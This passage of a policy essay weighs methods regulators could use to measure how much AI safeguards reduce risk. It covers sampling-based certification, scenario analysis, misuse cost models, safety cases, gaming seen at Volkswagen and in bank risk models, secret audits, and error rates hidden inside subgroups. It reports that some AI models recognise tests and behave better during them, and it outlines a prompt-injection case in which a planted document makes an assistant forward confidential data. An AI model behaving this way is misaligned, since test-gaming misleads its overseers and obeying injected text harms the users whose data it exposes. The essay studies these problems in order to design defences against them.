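The formula is valid only if the tests resemble real use, and it provides no way to check whether they do. If all 29,956 cases come from a hospital with few elderly patients, the result is weak evidence of how the system will perform at a hospital with many. Ten readings from each of 3,000 patients also provide much less evidence than one reading from each of 30,000 patients. The result applies only to the tested version of the software. After an update, the tester has to start again or argue that the change was too small to matter.

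### Telling one tool from another

Most of the harms in the triage example are common enough that the regulator needs to tell the tools apart rather than look for a record with no harms. The table shows how many patients a study would need in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists. The figures in brackets are harms per 10,000 patients.

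| Comparison | Patients in each group |
|---|---|
| Tool A (90) and tool B (45) | 4,100 |
| Tool B (45) and tool C (28) | 15,600 |
| Tool B (45) and doctors alone (60) | 28,700 |
| Tool C with its safeguard (28) and without it (30) | 894,000 |

A few hospitals could therefore detect the difference between tool A and tool B within months, if they recognised the harms and counted them the same way. Showing that tool B does better than the doctors would take a bigger study, but its size would be reasonable for a product that many hospitals might buy.

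A safeguard that consists of software can be tested more easily, even where the last row makes testing look impractical. The tester runs the same recorded cases with the safeguard on and then off, and looks only at the patients for whom it made a difference. Tool C's safeguard helps 2 patients in 10,000 and harms none, so 25,000 recorded cases should include about five patients it helped. If the safeguard were as likely to harm as to help, the chance that all five changes were improvements would be 1 in 32.

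A replay like this is the most useful test for anyone who wants to reward net risk reduction, because it can show whether a single safeguard made things better or worse. It has two weaknesses. It shows which rankings changed, so a doctor still has to judge which changes would have hurt somebody. It also leaves out how people respond. A recording can't show whether a false alarm would have drawn a nurse away from another patient, so a replay is likely to miss the harm an alarm does. To measure that harm, hospitals would have to try the tool with real nurses, with the alarm on for some shifts and off for others.

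### Certifying a neural network by sampling

*Bounding the Black Box* proposes basing an official certificate on sampling. In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which the limit applies. For a car's camera, the range might include glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. The authority has to publish both before anyone tests the product. This is the best part of the proposal, because it prevents the company from setting the acceptance criterion it has to meet.

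The second stage uses two existing statistical tools, called RoMA and gRoMA. For a network that detects pedestrians, the steps are:

1. Pick pictures at random from those in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of each picture, within the authority's range.
3. Record how confident the network is in its favourite wrong answer for each copy.
4. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and try rescaling them if they don't.
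5. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure.
6. Average the results over all the pictures and add a margin for sampling error. The network passes if the total is within the authority's limit.

The bell curve lets a tester estimate the rate of failures that are too rare to observe. Suppose the wrong answers in 1,000 copies score 0.20 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a failure requires a score of 0.50. That is six standard deviations above the average, and under a normal distribution about one score in a billion would be that high. Under a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails, with the same average and standard deviation, it would be about one in 10,000. The check in step 4 would probably catch a difference that large, but 1,000 scores are too few to confirm the shape of the curve at the one-in-a-billion level.

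For very small networks, a slower method can calculate the exact failure rate. On networks of about 300 neurons, designed to prevent aircraft collisions, RoMA's estimates differed from the exact figures by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. This is encouraging, but it matters how small a failure rate the tester is looking for. In another comparison, which added typing errors to text, RoMA estimated that a language model's answer would survive 94.44% of the time, and the true figure was 94.61%. An error of 0.17 percentage points is harmless when more than 5% of cases fail. It would swamp a limit of one failure in a million. (The scores for typing errors also often fail the normality check, so the method can't formally certify such results even when its estimates turn out to be accurate.)

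The paper illustrates the procedure with an automatic braking system and aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The authority divides this allowance among glare, lens damage and noise, and weights each by how often it occurs. If glare affects 5% of driving and the network misses the pedestrian in one glare picture in 1,000, glare contributes 1 in 20,000 to the total. Weighting is a good idea because the authority could then give credit for a sun shield that makes glare rarer, even though the shield leaves the network unchanged.

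The case study is a proof of concept and reports no measured failure rates. Its limit also looks out of reach. Aviation's limit is a rate per hour, while the test gives a probability per picture, and a camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour. The margin in step 6 is a bigger obstacle. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that holds for almost any data but tends to make the margin much wider than necessary. At 99% confidence, the formula requires about 2.3 billion billion pictures for a margin of one in a billion, and about 23,000 for a margin of one percentage point. The method is therefore unsuitable for braking, but it suits products for which society would accept a failure rate of a few per cent.

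The certificate is also narrow in scope. The "system" it covers is the neural network, without the brakes, the driver or the road. Because step 1 selects pictures that the network already gets right, the test measures how stable the right answers are, not how often the network makes mistakes on ordinary pictures. A triage tool that mistook every heart attack of a certain kind for indigestion could still do well. *Bounding the Black Box* excludes deliberate attacks, unfairness and inputs outside the authority's range, and warns that random sampling may miss a small but catastrophic weakness. A tester could credit a safeguard that works inside the software, such as a filter that rejects blurred pictures, by sampling with and without it, but the method cannot account for what nurses and drivers do.

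### Following scenarios from hazard to harm

Probabilistic risk assessments of nuclear plants rely on known failure rates for parts such as pumps and valves, but an AI model has no such parts. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses scenarios as the nuclear assessments do, but with less precision.

Assessors can start with four aspects of a system: what it can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of the world it could affect. They take one item at a time, such as knowledge of computer security, and ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They consider harm from competence as well as error, since a system that is very good at persuasion may be more dangerous than one that is bad at arithmetic. They also look at pairs of items that are harmless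 separately but could cause harm together.

The assessors then trace how each hazard could lead to harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant stores documents from outside the company. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. The assistant later retrieves it while answering a routine question, follows the instructions, and forwards confidential data. Writing out the steps shows where a safeguard could interrupt them and which safeguards would come too late.

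Finally, the assessors place the likelihood and severity of each scenario in broad bands, record their reasons, and combine the scenarios in a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues defend these rough estimates on the grounds that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is better than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

Their "whole system" is the broadest of any method here, since it includes the model, its tools, its users and the institutions that depend on it. But the bands are too wide for comparing similar products. If each band covers a factor of ten, say from 10 to 100 harms in 10,000, all three triage tools and the unaided doctors fall in the same one. A safeguard that halves the risk may leave a scenario in the same band, so the rating would not show the improvement. The method is better at accounting for harms that safeguards cause, at least qualitatively, because an assessor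 can start a new scenario from the safeguard itself, such as one about the triage tool's false alarms.

Rough figures can still be useful. SaferAI, which works on measuring AI risk, describes the first big risk assessment of nuclear reactors, from 1975, in its summary *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. The assessment drew intense criticism, and the US regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But it had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the spectacular failures regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, began with such events.

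### Putting a price on misuse

SaferAI has tried to do for AI misuse what that study did for reactors. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine types of cyberattack. Each model multiplies four quantities:

> yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminals each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the four quantities to 120, 30, 8% and $250,000, the expected damage rises to $72 million, or 3.6 times as much, although no single quantity rose by more than 60%. Errors multiply in the same way, so an analyst who overestimates each quantity by half will get a total about five times too high.

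For the baseline, the team used data from before criminals made much use of AI. It then asked experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve problems of a given difficulty from two standard hacking tests. Nine security experts answered for one type of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. They gave up to 50 estimates each, discussed their disagreements, and then estimated again. The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight types, the team had an AI model simulate the experts.

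In seven of the nine risk models, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The size of the increase is much less certain. Human experts and simulated experts both completed the ransomware model, and the human experts' estimate of the increase was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The two groups mostly agreed about the chance that each step of an attack would succeed, but disagreed about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using their numbers for decisions, and SaferAI hasn't yet checked the models against real incidents.

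A more basic problem for a regulator interested in safeguards is that the models assume attackers have full access to everything the AI system can do, and that defenders don't improve. A company that catches most of the hackers among its users would get the same figure as one that never looks for them. The models therefore estimate risk before safeguards, which is one of the two numbers needed to calculate a net reduction. The other number, the risk that remains with safeguards in place, is harder to estimate than it may seem. If monitoring stops 60% of attackers, damage will fall by less than 60%, because some of them will download an open-weight model instead.

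*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. The diagram includes the defenders' safeguards, so an analyst can change one and recalculate the risk. The probabilities are hard to fill in because the number required can grow exponentially as the diagram gets more complex, and there is little historical data to base them on.

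Most current risk models also treat their quantities as unrelated. According to the workshop paper, this assumption is rarely justified, and a model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that could be related. For example, an attack that becomes more profitable will attract more attackers, so damage and frequency rise together. Treating them as unrelated is like multiplying the failure rates of two checks that share a blood pressure cuff, when a faulty cuff could make both fail.

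A critic raised this problem in the comments on SaferAI's summary and suggested asking experts to estimate the total damage directly, since they would allow for such reactions implicitly. SaferAI answered that experts find narrow questions easier and that a detailed model shows where they disagree, but conceded that the biggest drawback of its models is probably that they are static. The critic's method may well predict the total better. But a regulator can't work out from a total alone how much any safeguard contributed, so a scheme that rewards safeguards for their effect needs something like SaferAI's models, with better data.

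Two surveys have asked experts to estimate risk directly. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked a small group about programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. The experts' median estimate of the chance of a $10 billion attack in 2026 would roughly triple if AI systems that can build such programs became widely available. They disagreed about which safeguards would help most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about catastrophes over the next five years, such as a million deaths. On current trends, they put the chance at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of risk. With pragmatic safeguards, five areas stayed above 10%, and none fell to 5% or below. The difference between these two sets of estimates comes close to an estimate of net risk reduction for the whole world, but it relies on averaged opinions about things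 that have never happened, and it can't be divided among companies.

The risk from biological weapons is even harder to measure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applied SaferAI's approach to both cyberattacks and biology, and found the biological evidence too limited to support a numerical threshold.

### Arguments that combine the evidence

Much of what a regulator needs to know about a system can't be expressed as one number, but a safety case can combine test results with other kinds of evidence. Suppose the maker of tool B claims that, in departments with at least two triage nurses, patients come to less harm with the tool than with doctors alone. It could support the claim with a replay of recorded cases, a trial that measures how many wrong rankings the nurses catch, a set of scenarios for rare failures, and a plan for noticing if results get worse. The replay would come with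 a margin of error, but the maker would also have to argue in the safety case that the recorded patients resemble next year's patients, which is a matter of judgement.

In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues treat safety cases as a complement to risk models. The models produce probabilities, and the safety case is the argument for why those probabilities justify a decision.

Wisakanto and colleagues see two weaknesses in this kind of argument. A company can choose a setting that makes the argument easy, such as one with two triage nurses on duty, even though that may be rare on a Sunday night. The argument can also fail if a single claim is false. If it depends on four independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 66%. A reader who found each claim convincing on its own could easily miss this.

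A reviewer can test how much a safeguard contributes to a safety case by removing it from the argument and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the safeguard deserves little credit. The case is less likely to include the harm that a safeguard such as an alarm causes, because its author is arguing that the system is safe, so the regulator would have to ask for that explicitly. The author also decides how much the case covers and how much uncertainty it reports, and uncertainty is easier to hide in a fluent safety case than in a table of estimates.

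### Harms that nobody listed

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that risk assessment wrongly assumes that people can list harms in advance, that causes have stable effects, and that the rules themselves don't change behavior. AI systems operate among companies, users and institutions that adapt to one another. Their interaction can cause harm even when no single part is faulty, and a rule that suppresses harm in one place may push it somewhere less visible. On this view, better risk models won't help, because risk isn't a property of the product itself.

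Paz is right that no list of hazards will be complete. Wisakanto and colleagues agree, and designed their method to sample possible hazards systematically instead of trying to list them all. This only partly solves the problem, because a sample can miss an important hazard.

A better answer is to count what happens to patients. A hospital that compares deaths before and after it adopts a triage tool doesn't need to know in advance how the tool might cause them. If nurses gradually stop examining patients because the ranking looks authoritative, the total will include the resulting deaths even though nobody predicted the cause. But this method only captures harm that the hospital counts. If the tool sends worried patients home to their family doctors, and some die there, the hospital's figures will improve. Paz's point about displaced harm is therefore a good reason to count harm outside the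 hospital too. It is a stronger objection to a fixed list of safeguards, which depends on a list of hazards drawn up in advance and doesn't measure results at all.

The objection is much stronger for general-purpose models, which have no obvious group of people to count. But Paz's own remedy is to monitor the effects of rules, simulate them and revise them, which a regulator can't do without measuring something.

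### Rules that can't wait for good measurements

A demand for measurement could also become an excuse for delay. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares recent calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's calls for more research in the 1960s. Companies hold much of the evidence and can choose what to disclose. They may also avoid creating it, since lawyers commonly advise them not to write down dangers in documents that a court might later see.

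Casper and colleagues separate rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind and a requirement to print nutrition facts is the second. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels produce evidence. They propose 15 measures of the second kind for AI, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, monitoring reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part, while the US had fully adopted only one.

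This is a convincing case for having rules before the measurements are good, but not a case against rewarding measured reductions in risk. If a company can't show how much its safeguards reduce risk, the regulator can withhold the reward and leave the ordinary duties in place, so the company gains nothing by not knowing. Several of the 15 measures would also supply the incident counts and test results that the methods above lack.

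Casper and colleagues take the burden of compliance a little too lightly. They say that registering a model by mistake means some extra paperwork, which is fair for registration. Producing fifteen sets of documents is a heavier burden, particularly for a small company whose engineers would otherwise be testing the product. They do ask for outside scrutiny of the documents, without which the duties could prove as ineffective as New York's hiring audits.

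Their warning about bias in the evidence is harder to answer. Researchers study what they can measure. It is fairly easy to train a language model not to make openly prejudiced statements, but subtler prejudice remains in the words it associates with different groups. A reward for measured risk reduction would likewise lead companies to focus on the harms they can measure. The triage company would work on wrong rankings, which it can count in a replay, and neglect the slow loss of skill among nurses who no longer practise ranking patients themselves. A regulator that offers the reward should at least publish which harms the measurement leaves out, so that people don't assume those harms are absent.

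## How measured risk can be manipulated

If a low risk figure earns a company lighter inspections or a lower fee, the company can get that reward by making its product safer or by making the figure misleading. Volkswagen and a group of large German banks show how misleading such figures can be. AI companies could use similar methods, and others that suit software particularly well.

### Cars that recognised the test

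American regulators use laboratory tests to check whether a car stays within the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, which are harmful air pollutants. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the US, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected the test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit.

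The study that exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating was meant to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean. The International Council on Clean Transportation paid West Virginia University about $69,000 to test three cars sold in the US. In the laboratory, one Volkswagen emitted half the limit and another about a third, according to the team's slides, Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*. When the team drove the cars around California with portable instruments, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The tests took place in spring 2013, but Volkswagen's engineers did not admit to using software to cheat until September 2015.

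The EPA had seen this kind of cheating in the 1990s, when makers of heavy truck engines programmed them to pass the official test and then switch to a mode that saved fuel and polluted more. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, report that the extra pollution may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. They conclude that an outcome-based rule can be only as effective as its test, and that regulators have to keep looking for evasion. After the Volkswagen case, the EPA began screening cars for such software.

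Volkswagen has paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, a Norwegian news report. But a gap between laboratory and road emissions doesn't always mean that a company cheated. In July 2026 an English judge rejected most of the main allegations against five other carmakers, as Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports. She ruled that a "defeat device" must have the purpose of making the emissions controls work differently when it senses a test. Proving that purpose is much harder for a regulator than proving that emissions differ between the laboratory and the road.

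### Banks that estimated their own risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under the older international rules, a bank needed roughly the same capital for every business loan. From 2007, a bank with an approved risk model could hold less capital for a loan if the model gave the borrower a low probability of defaulting within a year. This rewarded banks for low risk as measured by the banks themselves.

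*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examined how 45 German banks used risk models from 2008 to 2012. Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so the same bank had some loans where a low risk estimate reduced the capital it had to hold and others where it did not.

| | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loans where a lower estimate saved capital | 1.76% | 2.59% |
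| Loans where the estimate had no effect on capital | 2.62% | 2.17% |

The banks underestimated risk only where a lower estimate reduced the capital they had to hold. Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same firm in the same year and found them 22% to 29% lower where they saved capital, so differences between borrowers can't explain the gap. The bias was largest among the loans that appeared safest, where a small change in the estimate saved the most capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, the banks predicted that 0.06% would default, and 0.53% did. Yet they charged more interest on the loans where lower estimates saved capital, which suggests that they knew the real risk. With accurate estimates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

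Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of outright fraud, and they accept that there could be other explanations. Risk estimates for existing loans did not fall when the new rules took effect for them. The bias was greater in loans made after the reform, perhaps because staff stopped recording unfavourable impressions of borrowers. A triage company's figures could go wrong in the same way if an engineer who suspects the test is too easy has no reason to mention it.

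### Four ways to improve an AI system's score

The simplest way to manipulate measured risk is to choose easy test conditions. A company that makes a medical triage tool could test it on patients with complete records and common illnesses, and leave out confused elderly patients who can't describe their symptoms. The tool would make fewer errors in the test without becoming any safer.

A company could also choose a baseline that makes its tool look safer. Tool B harms 45 patients in 10,000, and doctors alone harm 60, a reduction of 15. If the company found a hospital where exhausted junior doctors harmed 90, it could report a reduction of 45. Both comparisons would be accurate, so the regulator could object to the second only if it had set the baseline itself.

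A company can also retest a product until it passes. Suppose a dangerous product has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the company can run the test 27 times and report only the best result, the chance rises to 75%.

Meta tested 27 private versions of its AI models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before it released Llama 4 in 2025. The leaderboard ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the leaderboard let a few developers test many versions and publish only the best score. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the margin of error, so luck alone could move a model past four others.

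Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies it criticised, and the paper gives inconsistent figures for how much extra versions help in simulations. The leaderboard also measures what users like rather than safety. But the experiment with identical copies is easy to understand and hard to dispute, and the same thing would happen with a safety test. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every score and let no one withdraw one.

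Some general-purpose AI models can distinguish a test from real use and behave differently in each, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for an international scientific report.

### A failure rate with conditions attached

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes defences against all of these except the flattering baseline. The proposal replaces a general statement that a system is safe with a *conformance claim*, which is a failure rate for a declared mix of uses, with a stated confidence level and an expiry date. The claim covers one fixed version of the system, including its instructions and tools.

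For the triage tool, the company might claim with 97.5% confidence that the software ranks fewer than 5% of critically ill patients too low, provided that no more than a fifth of them are over 80. The claim might expire after 50,000 patients. It would also name a fallback, such as doctors working alone, to take over if the claim expired, the software changed or monitoring showed too many errors. In deVadoss's simulations, a system meets the 5% limit if it fails at most 11 of 400 test cases (2.75%), which leaves a margin for chance.

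A company can lower its tool's measured failure rate by misdeclaring the mix of patients. Suppose the tool fails for 2% of younger patients and 12% of those over 80. If half the patients are over 80, it fails 7% of the time and should not pass. If the company declares that only a fifth are over 80, and the auditor chooses test cases to match, the measured failure rate falls to 4%.

deVadoss would let the regulator compare the declared mix with the patients who actually arrive, and charge a penalty that grows with the square of the difference. In the invented example below, the certificate is worth €1 million, and each percentage point of misdeclaration raises the chance of getting it by two points. The penalty column shows only what the company pays beyond what an honest one would.

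| Misdeclared by | Expected gain | Extra penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | €20,000 | €2,000 | €18,000 |
| 5 points | €100,000 | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| 10 points | €200,000 | €200,000 | €0 |
| 20 points | €400,000 | €800,000 | −€400,000 |

The penalty exceeds the company's gain for a large lie but not for a small one, because a lie one-tenth the size brings one-tenth of the gain and one-hundredth of the penalty. Doubling the penalty in this example would reduce the most profitable lie from 5 points to 2.5, but no finite penalty would reduce it to zero.

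The penalty does limit how much risk the company can hide. A lie can never earn more than the certificate is worth, so the company won't tell one whose extra penalty exceeds that value. deVadoss derives a general limit from this:

> hidden failure rate ≤ ½ × (highest failure rate − lowest failure rate) × √(number of uses × value of certificate ÷ penalty weight)

If the failure rate is 2% in one group of patients and 12% in another, and the penalty weight is ten times the certificate's value, the company can hide at most 2.2 percentage points of failure. Quadrupling the weight halves this limit. A regulator can therefore choose how much hidden risk to tolerate and set the penalty to match. It doesn't need to prove that anyone lied, but a company that made an honest mistake about its patients would also pay the penalty.

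deVadoss would draw test cases at random from real use, so that a system can't tell which cases are being checked and behave better on them. The auditor chooses which cases to check before the first one arrives and publishes the list in encrypted form, so nobody can read it early and the auditor can't change it later.

In the simulations, a system has a true failure rate of 6%, above the 5% limit, but cuts its failures by 60% whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises every test case, it is certified 74% of the time. If it recognises half of them, it is certified 8.7% of the time, and with a secret audit it is certified 0.2% of the time.

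A secret audit needs live cases, so it can't show that a triage tool is safe before any hospital uses it. A hospital could partly solve this by running the tool in the background for a few months while nurses rank patients without seeing its results.

A company that updates its software often needs many certificates, and each test gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck. deVadoss compares three ways to limit this risk. The regulator could halve the permitted chance of error at each new test, keep it the same every time, or give the company an error budget that shrinks when a system fails and grows when one passes.

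The simulations covered 24 tests in a row. Most of the systems were clearly acceptable, and the rest were exactly at the limit, where they should not pass.

| Rule | Acceptable systems certified | Series with at least one wrong certificate | Wrong certificates as a share of all (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the permitted error each time | 21% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Allow the same error each time | 94% | 23% | 2% |
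| Budget that shrinks and grows | 92% | 34% | 3% |

Halving the permitted error each time prevents almost all wrong certificates, but after about 15 tests it becomes so strict that hardly any good system passes. The error budget looks slightly worse here than allowing the same error each time, but it works better when a company keeps submitting bad systems. Under the guarantee that deVadoss cites, 20 such companies could expect at most one wrong certificate between them, however often each one tried. If the permitted error stayed the same, a company that kept trying would eventually get a certificate. The budget has to cover the whole company, because otherwise the company could split one product into several and get a new budget for each.

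### Counting the cost of the fallback

When a system gets worse, the company or the regulator has to decide whether to withdraw it. deVadoss shows that if they look only at a record of failures, they will always favour withdrawal when the fallback fails less often, because the record leaves out the fallback's other drawbacks.

Suppose an update makes the triage tool harm 80 patients in 10,000, while doctors alone harm 60. Withdrawing the tool prevents 20 harms. If society values preventing each harm at €50,000, the benefit is €1 million, or €100 per patient. If the doctors' extra work costs €150 per patient, withdrawal costs more than it saves, but the incident record will show only the improvement. (The cost includes whatever happens to other patients while the doctors are busy with triage.)

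A record that counts only the AI system's failures is worse still. If tool B harms 45 patients and doctors would harm 60 without it, withdrawing the tool would cut recorded harms to zero but raise actual harms by a third. The remedy is to count harms both with the tool and without it. But the company usually supplies the figure for harms without the tool, and it has an obvious reason to exaggerate it.

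### Who judges the outcomes

All of deVadoss's numerical evidence is synthetic. The simulations contain no real AI system, and deVadoss designed them after drafting the mathematical results, so they illustrate those results but don't test them independently. The mathematical results also assume that the regulator can see how people actually use the system. A regulator could learn this from a hospital's admission records, but might not be able to from a private company's logs.

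A company could defeat even a perfectly secret audit by controlling who judges the outcomes, an attack the paper leaves open. If the company's own doctors decided whether a patient in the "not urgent" queue had been critically ill, they could describe a death that reflected badly on the company as impossible to foresee. Choosing the cases at random would not prevent this. deVadoss says the judges must be independent, and that statistics can't ensure this. The problem is more serious for triage than for bank loans, because a missed payment is much harder to reinterpret than a medical record.

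### Whether checklists are safer from gaming

Companies can also game lists of safeguards, most simply by adopting safeguards in name only. A checklist would not have caught Volkswagen's cheating, because the cars had emissions controls that worked when inspectors tested them. The older bank rules also required about the same capital for every business loan, which gave banks a reason to choose riskier loans that paid more interest.

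Even so, Behn and colleagues think simpler rules with less discretion for banks could work better, because a regulator can enforce them more easily. This is a strong argument against letting companies estimate their own risk, but a much weaker one against a test that the regulator designs and an independent body carries out.

False figures are easier to detect than useless safeguards, because later events can contradict them. University research under a small contract was enough to expose Volkswagen, and a comparison of predictions with defaults exposed the banks' estimates. A company that installs a useless alarm has complied with the rule and told no lies, so an inspector can find the problem only by measuring the alarm's effect. Detecting false figures can still take years. Volkswagen deceived regulators for nearly seven years, and the banks' estimates were too low in every year of the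 study.

An undetected false figure can do more harm than a padded checklist. Volkswagen used its test results to sell cars with the emissions controls turned down, and the banks used their estimates to hold less capital. A useless safeguard mostly wastes money and attention, although a checklist can also let a dangerous product like tool A into hospitals. These few cases can't establish which does more harm overall, but the damage in them came from rewarding companies before anyone had compared their figures with real results. A regulator could avoid much of that damage by making the reward provisional and withdrawing it if the results are worse than the company predicted, whether or not the company meant to mislead.

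## Whether risks to people's rights can be offset

Even an accurate figure for net risk reduction can hide that some people are worse off. Subtracting the harms a safeguard creates from the harms it prevents assumes that one scale can measure both and that a gain for some people can make up for a loss to others. These assumptions are reasonable for many injuries, but they are much harder to defend for fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, which the EU AI Act also protects.

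### What an average can hide

Suppose a triage tool ranks 2% of critically ill patients too low if they speak the hospital's language, and 20% if they don't. If nine patients in ten speak it, the average error rate is:

> 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

The tool passes a 5% limit, although it fails one in five of the patients who can't easily tell the nurse what is wrong. deVadoss gives the general condition for this. The average stays within the limit whenever the group's share of all users is smaller than:

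> (limit − error rate for everyone else) ÷ (group's error rate − error rate for everyone else)

In this example the result is 3 ÷ 18, or 16.7%, so the group could include almost one patient in six before the average exceeded the limit.

A bigger test makes the problem worse because it measures the same misleading average failure rate more precisely. In one of deVadoss's calculations, a system fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 5% of its users, and 2% of the time for everyone else. It passes a test of 400 random cases 63% of the time, and a test of 1,600 random cases 99.8% of the time.

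The auditor could examine the group's results separately, but an ordinary test includes too few cases from the group. If the group makes up a tenth of patients, a test of 400 cases will include about 40 from the group. Even if the tool gets all 40 right, the auditor can be 97.5% confident only that its error rate for the group is below about 9%, not that it is below 5%.

deVadoss calculates that an auditor needs 312 cases from a group to have an 80% chance of passing a tool whose true error rate for that group is 2%. An auditor who picks cases at random from all users has to examine many more to get those 312.

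| Group's share of users | Total cases needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1,560 |
| 10% | 3,120 |
| 5% | 6,240 |
| 1% | 31,200 |

A guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of patients therefore requires 100 times as many cases as are needed from the group itself. An auditor who can identify the group in hospital records could pick its 312 cases directly and avoid most of the extra sampling, but a small hospital might take years to see that many cases from the group. The hospital would also have to record who belongs to the group, and recording ethnicity or disability creates a privacy risk.

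Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that a provider has a reason to collect less data if it is allowed to treat a harm it has never observed as having zero probability. They call it "risk hacking" when companies choose whichever interpretation of risk suits them.

The regulator has to choose the groups before the test, or a company could report only the groups on which its tool performs well. Separate checks on women and on patients over 80 could still miss a high error rate among women over 80. But ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, and no audit could cover them all. deVadoss sensibly advises that where a regulator doesn't require separate checks, it should state plainly that the guarantee covers only the average.

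### When the losers can be known in advance

Net risk reduction has the same problem. Tool B harms 45 patients in 10,000, compared with 60 for doctors alone. That average could combine a rate of 30 in 10,000 among patients who speak the hospital's language with 180 in 10,000 among the tenth who don't. If doctors alone harm both groups at the same rate, then for every 10,000 patients the tool prevents 27 harms in the first group and adds 12 in the second, a net reduction of 15 even though the second group's risk triples.

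The low blood pressure alarm, which saves 12 patients and harms 4 others, also helps some people at the expense of others. But if every patient has the same chance of being saved and the same chance of being harmed, the alarm lowers everyone's risk, so any patient would have reason, before arriving at the hospital, to want it used. A patient who doesn't speak the language would have no such reason to want tool B. The objection to offsetting is much stronger when the people who will lose can be known in advance.

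Passenger-side airbags, for example, saved more lives than they took, but they killed children, so parents could have known beforehand which passengers faced the extra danger.

A limit for each group would catch cases like these, but the regulator should also check how the group would fare without the tool. If doctors working without it harm 250 in 10,000 patients who don't speak the language, tool B's 180 would be an improvement for those patients, even though it is six times the rate for everyone else. Banning the tool for being unequal would then hurt the people the ban was meant to protect. The regulator could instead approve it on condition that the company narrows the gap by a fixed date, for example by adding a translated questionnaire.

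### Harms without a common unit

Adding up different harms means weighting each one by its severity, and it is hard to say how much weight to give a leaked medical record.

Gasiola and colleagues report that the European Commission, in its impact assessment for the AI Act, said it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money. Courts do award money for some violations. An EU court, for example, ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. But that sum was compensation for breaking the law, and a company can't make such transfers lawful by paying each person €400.

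Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead of putting a value on each. A court ranks two interests when it decides that one person's privacy outweighs another's freedom to do business, and its decisions over many cases show roughly how much weight it gives to each. A ranking is enough to decide which systems need the strictest rules, but not to subtract one harm from another, because we can know that a leaked record is worse than an hour's wait without knowing how many hours of waiting would equal one leak.

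Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, doubt that technical standards can ever measure rights faithfully. They argue that chemicals and machinery cause observable harm, whereas rights are "political constructs", and whether someone has interfered with one depends on the circumstances. They also question whether a provider should judge what residual risk is acceptable, since the people who bear the risk might judge it very differently.

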